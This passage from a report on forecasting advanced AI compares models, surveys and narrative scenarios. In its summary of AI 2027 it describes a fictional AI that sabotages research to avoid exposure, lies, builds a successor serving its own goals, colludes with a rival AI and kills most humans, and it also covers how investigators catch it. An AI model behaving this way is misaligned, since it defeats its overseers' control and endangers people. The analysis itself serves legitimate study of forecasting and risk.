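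The authors conceded some of titotal's points and later replaced the model. The new model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Much of that change came from a different input: the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could automate all coding. They kept the option of a faster-than-exponential trend. By August 2026, they listed disagreement over that trend among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, because different views of the curve lead to vastly different dates.

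### The AI Futures Model in August 2026

In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and the automated work then speeds up further research. To get a date for the automated coder, the authors still have to decide how much effective compute it needs. Since August they have done this in three ways:

| Basis for the requirement | Trend that the authors extend | What they have to judge | Main weakness |
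|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's measurements | The horizon at which a company could do without human coders | Perhaps no finite horizon is enough |
| Coding uplift | The factor by which AI speeds up software engineers | Today's uplift and how fast it is growing | Uplift is hard to measure |
| Revenue | The leading AI developer's annual revenue | Revenue at the time of the first automated coder | Revenue also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips |

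Of the three methods, the authors most trust uplift, which measures how much AI speeds up human coders. Commenters on the update doubted two of the methods. One asked how a speed-up for human coders could show that AI can work without them. The authors expect a continuous transition, in which AI takes on more of the work until none is left for humans. Others pointed out that generous financing can raise revenue even when the technology doesn't improve.

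Each author runs the model with their own inputs. According to figures a reader quoted in the comments at the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's uplift-based version gave a median of October 2027 for the automated coder, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and 90% by May 2031. His median for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was November 2028. The version run by Brendan Halstead, the group's third forecaster, gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% in his own forecast.

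All three ways of setting the requirement led to similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He got a similar answer by checking *AI 2027* against events. The group estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and a pace of 75% would put the automated coder in mid-2027. But the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, except that Lifland saw the output of a simple uplift model before settling his uplift inputs. They accept that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

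### A worked example

The simple uplift model needs only three inputs, so anyone can check it by hand. An engineer who works twice as fast with AI has an uplift of 2x, and one who gets no benefit has an uplift of 1x. The model assumes that the benefit, uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. The AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's inputs as an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months, and 20x for an automated coder. The benefit therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

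number of doublings = log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, this gives May 2028. The full model's date based on uplift is seven months earlier, partly because each doubling in that model takes less time as AI takes over more of the work.

The date changes a lot with the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.5 months | May 2027 |
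| 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 7 months | 30 months | February 2029 |
| 10 months | 42 months | Early 2030 |

The two shortest doubling times come from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken at face value, the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. The second survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly. The forecast shifts by six months depending on whether it uses the survey data or his colleagues' view.

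The forecast date depends more on today's uplift than on the target uplift. With the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported for today's uplift, the date is September 2027. With 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, it is about May 2030. Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the uplift the full model typically implies for an automated coder, adds less than four months.

### What changed in November 2026

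Three months later, the forecasts had changed again. In its report on the acceleration at Anthropic, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August version, the most aggressive of the three, had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

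The group responded by keeping only the runs of the model in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November. In those runs the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to the best human research team, was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May made the date later. The group also tried several simpler extrapolations. Most gave dates between July and December 2027, but one based on reported productivity gains gave mid-2028.

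Discarding most of a model's runs is risky because the few that remain may match the new evidence for the wrong reasons. The group does not yet know why its model was so far off, and if the model's structure is flawed, the remaining runs have the same flaw. The simple extrapolations do not depend on the full model, so they are a useful check, but several rely on the same report about one company.

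Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes that report's implications. He thinks Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, so AI would explain less of the acceleration. He adds that even if the group is right about automated research, the report contains no evidence that such an AI would soon outperform experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect.

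### How much of the result comes from data?

Some inputs rest on good records. Companies' spending, the price of chips and the size of training runs have followed fairly regular trends, and Cotra forecast the first two well in 2020. The link between effective compute and real work is much less certain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reached much the same conclusions as the AI Futures Model using a simplified version of it, so the original's complexity does not seem to produce its early dates. Two inputs delayed the result most: how quickly software improvements become harder to find, and how slowly automation spreads across tasks as effective compute grows. METR also considers its estimates of software progress, the input that spoiled Cotra's forecast, highly uncertain.

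When data are scarce, modellers have to rely on judgment, which can move the forecast date as much as new evidence does. In the AI Futures Project's April update, Kokotajlo moved his median about a year and a half earlier, partly because he had cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double steadily every five months, that change alone moves the date about eight months earlier. Judgment can also lead to slower forecasts. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected a slowdown and assumed growth of five to seven times.

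With this freedom, modellers can unintentionally arrive at a date that sounds reasonable. A commenter on Alexander's retrospective at Astral Codex Ten suggested that this had happened to Cotra, and that if she had used the right figure for software progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the result respectable. Alexander replied that she had relied on the only suitable study available, and that her date would have been much too late even if she had adjusted its figure upwards. The commenter answered that she had other ways to reach an earlier date, since her 2022 revision shortened her timeline through about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of software progress.

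The rough calculation for her model supports Alexander on the narrower point. Using the study's unadjusted 68% a year would have cut the wait from 22 years to 18, while the true rate cuts it to 13. Her caution therefore explains less than half of the error, and the lack of a better study explains the rest. The calculation does not show whether she would have accepted a much earlier date if the data had pointed to one. Sarma and colleagues recommend that researchers outside the forecasting groups test the assumptions of influential models and compare their predictions with events, as happens with climate and economic models.

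## What do narrative scenarios predict, and how are they made?

In the most widely read scenarios, AI overtakes human experts within a few years. Others describe changes that take decades, and some give no dates. Some authors try to predict the most likely path, some want to show that a path is possible, and others want policymakers to prepare for a range of futures. A date in a scenario contradicts a survey or a model only if the author meant it as a prediction.

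### From coding agents to superintelligence

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company called OpenBrain sets out to build AIs that are good at AI research, so that each one helps build the next. *AI 2027* measures this help with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

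| Date in the story | Stage of AI development | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps OpenBrain's researchers with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute anything useful | 10 |
| September 2027 | Each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

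The multiplier on algorithmic progress rises much more slowly than the amount of labour. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, yet the multiplier is only four. Extra coders add little when there isn't enough computing power to run their experiments, and Agent-3 is still poor at deciding which experiments are worth running. Overall AI progress speeds up even less, because about half of it comes from adding computing power, which grows at its usual rate. In June, a multiplier of ten makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

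Governments shape much of the plot. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and the White House responds by tightening security at OpenBrain and trying to sabotage its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, and the public gets nothing close to Agent-3 until July, when the company releases a cheaper version and announces that it has achieved AGI.

Agent-4 then turns out to have the wrong goals. OpenBrain can check an AI's honesty only in narrow areas, so elsewhere the training rewards success and the appearance of honesty. Agent-4 learns to treat its rules as obstacles and secretly sabotages research that might expose it. The safety team gathers circumstantial evidence, which a whistleblower leaks in October. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

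The scenario has two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's own goals, and within months senior officials rely on the successor's advice. In 2029, the successor and its Chinese counterpart arrange a peace treaty under which an AI they design together replaces them both. Humans believe the new AI will serve everyone, but it serves only its designers' goals. In mid-2030, the new AI kills almost all humans with biological weapons when they get in the way of its factories.

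In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing memories, questions them separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It then trains weaker models that reason in plain English, which researchers can read. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President has rival American companies sell it most of their computing power. Humans stay in control and become very rich, although a committee of ten to twenty people oversees the AIs.

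Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, so a forecast that gave only a date would barely distinguish between them.

### How the authors wrote it

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (a kind of war game) and feedback from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In the story, AI speeds up its own development from 2027 on, so they adjusted the trends upwards for that period, with much less evidence.

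AI 2027 estimates the time between milestones by starting with how long human researchers alone would need to get from one to the next, then shortening that time according to how much AI would help. As a made-up example, if humans would need four years and AI makes the work ten times as fast, reaching the next milestone takes about five months. This method takes the scenario from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December.

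Lifland recalls on AXRP that the scenario's pace was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but by publication 2027 was only the authors' most likely year. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower. AI would then take between about ten weeks and five years to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. At the slowest pace, it would reach superintelligence at the end of 2031.

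The two endings are different kinds of forecast. The authors wrote the race ending first, as the course of events they found most plausible. They wrote the slowdown ending later, as a conditional forecast that starts from the same point, assumes a good outcome in which humans stay in control, and describes the most likely way to get there. They say their goal is predictive accuracy and that they aren't recommending either ending, though they do think the committee should vote to slow down.

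### An argument from trend lines

Ten months before *AI 2027* came out, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays in which he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He starts from the four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, when he thinks AI went from the level of a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He estimates that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each generally grow about 3.2-fold a year, which together makes tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. Companies also found ways to get more out of a trained model, for example by letting it use tools. If these trends continue for another four years, he expects another jump of the same size, from high-school student to expert.

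The growth rate is close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 10.7 times a year, so the arithmetic is fairly well supported. The comparison with schoolchildren is weaker, because no one has measured AI ability on a scale of school years. As in a compute-based model, deciding whether the effective compute available in 2027 is enough for AGI requires a separate judgment. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned that the work relies on "lots of speculation and projection".

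The later essays describe how automated research could lead from AGI to superintelligence and why the US government might take charge of the work. They describe particular events in much less detail than *AI 2027* does. Aschenbrenner mainly argues that an early date is possible and that almost nobody takes it seriously enough. He calls it "strikingly plausible", which is a weaker claim than "most likely".

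### A recommended future

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. Unlike the earlier scenario, it describes what its authors think should happen. In the story, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios that the aim is to spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026).

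Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains the rules of the exercise in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The authors decided that the American government would make only good decisions. Every other country has to behave believably, and may try to thwart America when it has reason to. China accepts the deal partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

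Neither side trusts the other, so the deal depends on inspection. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both can monitor. The authors calculate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which limits how long the rest of the plan can take. In the mid-2030s, development pauses once AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Under close guard, these AIs work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals people intend.

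Even with the slowdown in Plan A, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, according to a footnote that a reader quotes in the comments at the AI Futures Project. By comparison, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid.

Plan A is unusual among scenarios because its authors give it a probability. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, report this as a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

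One commenter on the announcement thinks the plan's political assumptions need more attention. The plan depends on American leaders believing by 2028 that a race to superintelligence is under way, and it leaves out the possibility that the government takes over the AI companies. Since the plan assumes good American decisions, the first objection mainly makes it seem unlikely. The second matters even if the plan is adopted, because a government that owned the companies might negotiate quite differently.

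### Slower accounts

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also try to describe the future they think likely, but they expect transformative effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own. The essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, aims to describe the median outcome without putting numbers on it.

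Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because a new capability has to pass through several stages before it affects society. Narayanan illustrates the stages with software in his slides for a World Bank conference. The first stage is invention, such as a language model that can write code. The second is innovation, when someone builds a product on the model, such as an AI code editor. In early adoption, individuals use the product to make simple apps. In the last stage, people adapt their habits and organisations to the technology, and software might become extremely personalised. A better model speeds up invention, but the later stages depend on product design, trust, regulation and people's willingness to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to shift towards supervising and controlling AI.

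They restated their position in November 2026, when they founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on whether it will start to improve itself. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. They contrast their view with "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles.

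The race ending of *AI 2027* fits that description well. America and China create special economic zones with few regulations, an AI tells human workers how to build each factory, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. *AI 2027* includes some delays, such as slow drug approval, but they hardly affect the plot. Its authors think a superintelligence could get around most human obstacles, while Kapoor and colleagues think those obstacles will determine how fast change happens.

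*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. The logic is fair, because a technology that spreads slowly at first may still do something new later, but it does not show that the spread will speed up. The normal-technology view also has a practical weakness, because a prediction of "decades" is hard to check. Several years of surprising news might not disprove it, whereas a story about March 2027 will be proved wrong soon after that month if nothing happens.

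Slow change can also end badly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI plotting to take over. Economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Competition makes it hard for firms and states to avoid giving these roles to AI. As they do, people lose leverage, and their votes and spending begin to count for less. These losses reinforce one another, because those who profit from AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

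Kulveit and colleagues want to show that this could happen. Their argument does not depend on a date or a sudden jump in capability, so it could hold even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace. It also casts doubt on the happier ending of *AI 2027*, in which most people no longer have real jobs. *AI 2027* compares that society to a poor country with giant oil fields, where almost all government revenue comes from one source.

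### Sets of several futures

Governments and policy institutes tend to publish several scenarios at once. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, which it calls "plausible and stretching". They are meant to help policymakers test their assumptions and find policies that would work in different futures. None has a probability attached. An earlier edition included a future called "AI Disappoints" as well as one in which AI becomes highly capable.

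*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, also has five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", or slump in progress, to an intelligence explosion. They differ mainly in how fast AI advances and how many organisations control the most advanced systems. In the slowest, the Plateau, models in 2026 still fail at basic reasoning and a shortage of data holds back progress. CFG staff developed the scenarios with a group of outside experts and sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

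The Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) describes a workshop that uses two scenarios for 2030, one slow and one fast. Participants from unions, industry and civil society were to imagine living in each, then work out what to start doing in 2026. The organisers prefer a concrete future to "an abstract debate about probabilities".

Leaving out the probabilities makes sense when a policy would help in every scenario, but less so when it would help in only one. A government considering an expensive income scheme for a world without jobs would want to know whether that world has a 2% or a 40% chance of happening, and five unweighted stories don't provide that information. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel partly fills this gap with its question about slow, moderate and rapid progress.

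### What a story adds and what it leaves out

A scenario has to put events in order and explain how one leads to another. In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2 helps China stay close behind, and eight months later the narrow gap makes the committee reluctant to stop using Agent-4. Separate probabilities for a theft and for a catastrophe would not show that connection. Forecasters in a tournament could estimate how much a theft would raise the risk of catastrophe, but someone has to think of the question first, and writing a scenario is one way to do that.

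Writing a scenario also makes authors work out how actors respond to one another. Plan A has to explain why China would sign the deal and what each side could do with hidden chips. A forecaster can give a 10% chance of a treaty without considering either question.

Readers can also check the details against real figures long before they learn whether superintelligence arrived on schedule. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's revenue in 2026 is $35 billion, AI uses 2.5% of American power capacity and the stock market rises by 30%. Some comparisons require judgment, since OpenBrain stands for whichever company is in the lead.

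A narrative scenario does not give the probabilities of alternative paths, even where the outcome depends on them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AIs begin reasoning in March 2027 in long strings of numbers that people cannot read. *AI 2027* says that if AIs still reason in mostly faithful English when they automate research, people will find it much easier to notice bad goals, and the whole story will be more optimistic. Much of the danger therefore depends on one technical choice, but *AI 2027* does not give the probability that companies will make it. To estimate risk from the scenario, a reader would need that probability and many others like it.

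### Do scenarios predict faster change?

The table compares the works by purpose and pace.

| Work | Purpose | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Predict the likeliest path | Superintelligence in December 2027 or April 2028 |
| Aschenbrenner | Show that a path is possible | AGI by 2027 |
| *AI 2040* | Show that a recommended path is possible | Superintelligence in 2040, or 2030 without a deal |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Predict the likeliest path | Transformation over decades |
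| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Show that a path is possible | No date |
| UK Government | Prepare for a range | Five versions of 2030 |
| CFG | Prepare for a range | From a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion |
| Partnership on AI | Prepare for a range | A slow and a fast version of 2030 |

Some of the most famous scenarios predict fast change, but scenarios as a class do not consistently do so. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people, including US Vice President JD Vance, have read *AI 2027*. Anyone who knows only that scenario and Aschenbrenner's essays will think scenarios agree much more than the table shows. However, these eight works are a small selection, not a representative sample of the genre.

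The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios are the best test of whether the narrative format itself produces early dates, because one team wrote them all in the same way. They range from stagnation to an intelligence explosion, so a dated narrative can describe slow progress as well as fast. But the team chose the scenarios to differ from one another, so their range does not show which pace its members expect.

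The two works that aim to predict the most likely path disagree by decades. One is a detailed story by people who expect AI to automate its own development, and the other is an essay by people who expect institutions to hold it back. The works differ in their authors' beliefs as well as their format, so comparing them cannot show whether writing a detailed story makes a forecaster expect faster change.

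## How much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions?

Two forecasts of advanced AI can differ in the milestone they predict, the conditions they assume, the number they report and the test used to judge them. These differences can explain a 69-year gap within one survey. They explain much less of the gap between the expert panel and the *AI 2027* group, and correcting for one of them widens that gap.

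### Tasks and occupations

The survey of AI researchers contains something close to an experiment on wording. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents about high-level machine intelligence and 774 about full automation of labour. They assigned the questions at random, so both groups should have held roughly the same beliefs. Yet the 50% date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence.

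High-level machine intelligence covers every task, and full automation of labour covers every occupation. Both questions told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier. The researchers put it decades later in all three surveys in the series:

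| Survey | High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance | Gap | Gap between the 10% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 11 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 21 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 10 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the two medians differ by 69 years, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected a war or a collapse would have had to allow for it when estimating the date of full automation, though it would take a lot of expected disruption to move the median that far.

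The question about occupations also came after respondents had estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case first may have led them to give a later date for the whole economy. The jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics, which includes the work that *AI 2027* expects AI to take over first. Other respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have estimated when machines would be adopted, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

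A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away (about 2040) with fixed probabilities and 34 years away (about 2057) with fixed years. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight to get the published date of 2047.

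The three-year gap between the survey's 2047 and the panel's 2050 therefore means little. Comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys is more reliable because they used the same wording. Even the slower 2023 version gave 34 years, which is shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37.

Forecasts can also differ in the opposite direction from what their milestones would suggest. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work and the panel's AGI does not, so AGI should come first. But the researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence is slightly earlier than the panel's date for AGI, even though the panel answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress.

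### Full speed, or whatever happens

Since August 2026, Kokotajlo's group has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible. A treaty or ban that slowed AI development would not count against these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute put no such condition on its AGI question, so panellists should allow for regulation, war and any other cause of delay.

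Forecasters do not always notice whether their dates allow for deliberate slowdowns. Before August, the *AI 2027* group's supplementary material implied that its dates did, but its members had given the matter little thought, and some were assuming no slowdowns. Panellists who answer many questions in one sitting may be no more consistent.

A made-up forecaster shows how much the condition can matter. Suppose they think that at full speed AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 70% chance by 2035. They also see some chance of an agreement like the one in *AI 2040*, which delays everything by ten years. The authors of that plan put the chance of something like it at 5–20%. At 20%, the forecaster's overall chance of AGI by 2030 is

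0.8 × 50% = 40%

and the overall chance reaches 50% only when the full-speed chance reaches 62.5%, in about 2033. With a 5% chance of an agreement, the median moves by only eight months.

Other delays would add to this, but they could explain the panel's answer by themselves only if they were very likely. The experts' medians imply roughly a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050. Someone who was 90% sure that AGI would be technically feasible by then would arrive at the same 40% only if they thought there was about a 56% chance that something would hold it back past 2050. That is possible, but it is a strong view about politics and war.

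### The year in the story

When *AI 2027* was published, the year in its title was earlier than its authors' medians for AGI. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the group began writing, and had been since late 2022, but he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's was 2031. The group kept the old date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and because moving the events by even a year would have taken what Lifland called on AXRP "a pretty large amount of work". Scott Alexander, announcing the scenario at Astral Codex Ten, suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a one-in-five chance that events go at least that fast.

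Many readers missed the distinction. Early in 2026, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and other newspapers ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the newspapers had compared the year the group had previously considered most likely with the output of a new model, and that some had attributed to Kokotajlo a result that used Lifland's inputs.

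The group did come to expect AGI later. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years, but comparing his new median with the scenario's 2027 makes the shift look more like three or four. The group accepted some of the blame for this confusion, because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently.

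The newspapers had used the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. That date can differ a good deal from the median date across many runs with varying inputs. Suppose a project has three stages, each of which independently takes one year with 60% probability and five years otherwise. With every stage at its median, the project takes three years. But the chance that all three stages take one year is only 22%, and the median for the whole project is seven years.

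Writing down the likeliest event at every step also makes a story too uneventful. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. An author who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include it, yet over 30 months the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few surprises for this reason. Some parts of a story, such as the AIs' goals, have no median. Lifland and his co-authors had to choose specific goals, so they listed the possibilities and picked the one they found most likely, although he recalls giving it only about a 10% or 20% chance.

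### One belief, three growth rates

The choice of summary can matter even more for economic growth than for dates. Imagine someone who sees a 20% chance that AI makes the economy grow by 20% a year and an 80% chance that growth stays at 2%. Their median forecast is 2%. Their mean is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

Someone who thinks 2% growth is most likely will still show growth of 20% in a scenario about AI transforming the economy, because a story about 2% growth would leave out the future they think people should prepare for. The same person would therefore look like a sceptic in a survey and a believer in explosive growth in a scenario.

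The median also responds strangely when this person changes their mind:

| Chance of 20% growth | Median | Mean | Growth in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 5.6% | 20% |
| 40% | 2% | 9.2% | 20% |
| 60% | 20% | 12.8% | 20% |

Doubling the chance of explosive growth from 20% to 40% changes neither the median nor the scenario. The median jumps tenfold once the chance reaches some point above 50%, while the scenario stays the same.

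The mean forecast depends on whether one averages growth rates or the resulting sizes of the economy. Suppose there is an 80% chance of 2% annual growth and a 20% chance of 20% annual growth. The mean growth rate is 5.6%, which would triple the economy in 20 years. But the economy would be 1.5 times its original size after 20 years of 2% growth and 38 times after 20 years of 20% growth, so its expected size is about nine times the original. The median growth rate of 2% is probably the least useful of these numbers for a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for the fast case.

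The forecasts also differ in how they combine people's answers. The panel's 2050 is the median expert's answer, whereas the survey's 2047 comes from averaging everyone's probability curves. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 95%, 40% and 40%. The average is 58%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% before 2040, but the median person's curve reaches 50% only after 2040. A few confident people can therefore move the survey's date more than the panel's.

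### Who decides that AGI has arrived?

The panel's date for AGI is when most panellists agree that it exists. That can come well after the first working system is built, because a company must first put an affordable version on sale and the panellists must then be convinced.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder four months before the public gets anything close to it. A panellist who believed the whole story might still reasonably answer 2028 if the question depended on public evidence. The delay would be longer if a company kept its strongest systems to itself. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes this point about Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. If the most powerful AIs are not quickly available outside the company, it may take longer to judge from public evidence whether the prediction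 was right.

The panel's question also depends on a vote in 2050, but the panel is planned to run for three years. Unless the organisers extend it, panellists have to imagine what a panel like theirs would conclude.

A test based on official statistics avoids these problems but may not be met until much later. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers surveyed participants about transformative AI, which they counted as having arrived once gross domestic product (GDP) in some year is more than 15% above that of any earlier year. A rebound from a recession would not count, because output has to exceed its previous peak. But AI would have to spread through much of the economy before the test was met. Even the 5% growth that the panel's median expert expects in 2050 after rapid AI progress would fall short. A forecaster could therefore expect human-level AI within a few years but transformative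 AI, by this definition, only after 2050.

### What remains when the questions match

The table puts rough numbers on the corrections to show how far they close the gap between *AI 2027* and the panel. It uses Lifland's median from January 2026, the later of the two authors' dates, to give the corrections the best chance of closing the gap. The last two rows contain guesses of three years for deliberate slowdowns, as in the example with a 20% chance of an agreement, and two years for release, price and the panel's agreement.

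| Comparison | *AI 2027* group | Panel's experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story's year against the panel's published median | 2027 | 2050 | 23 years |
| Replace the story's year with Lifland's median | 2035 | 2050 | 15 years |
| Drop the panel's assumption that AGI comes before 2100 | 2035 | About 2057 | 22 years |
| Allow for deliberate slowdowns | 2038 | About 2057 | 19 years |
| Allow for release and recognition | 2040 | About 2057 | 17 years |

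Replacing the story's year with a median narrows the gap by eight years, but including the panel's chance that AGI does not arrive this century restores almost all of the difference. Doubling both guesses would still leave a gap of 12 years. Using Kokotajlo's median instead of Lifland's would make the final gap about 21 years. The difference in required skill doesn't explain the gap either, since the *AI 2027* group's AGI has to match top human experts, while the panel's only has to beat the 90th-percentile professional.

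This fits the conclusion of Sarma et al. that unclear definitions cause only some of the disagreement about AGI, since even colleagues with the same data often disagree. Their report reviews existing work and presents no new data, so it does not measure how much of the disagreement has other causes.

In January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland worked in the same small group, used the same model and forecast the same definition of AGI, yet their median dates were four years apart. That gap is far smaller than the 17 years remaining between Lifland and the panel, but differences in wording or access to information cannot easily explain it.

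Experts can also disagree widely about an event much more concrete than AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 the panel's members forecast the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. They all had the same public list of problems and the same deadline, so vague definitions can hardly explain the spread.

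People may agree about near-term progress and still expect AGI at different times. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. But someone could expect equally fast gains and a much later date because they think test scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland's timelines and those of Mechanize, an AI start-up. That dispute is about how strongly high test scores suggest that the milestone is near, so defining the milestone more precisely would not settle it.

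## Does the method itself shift the answer?

A forecast can depend on the method even when similar people answer nearly the same question. When a survey switched from percentages to odds and gave examples of rare events, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction fell by a factor of 600,000. AI researchers gave a median date 17 years later when a survey asked for probabilities instead of years. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI scenarios, so the evidence about their effect comes from older psychology research.

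### Does detail make an event seem more likely?

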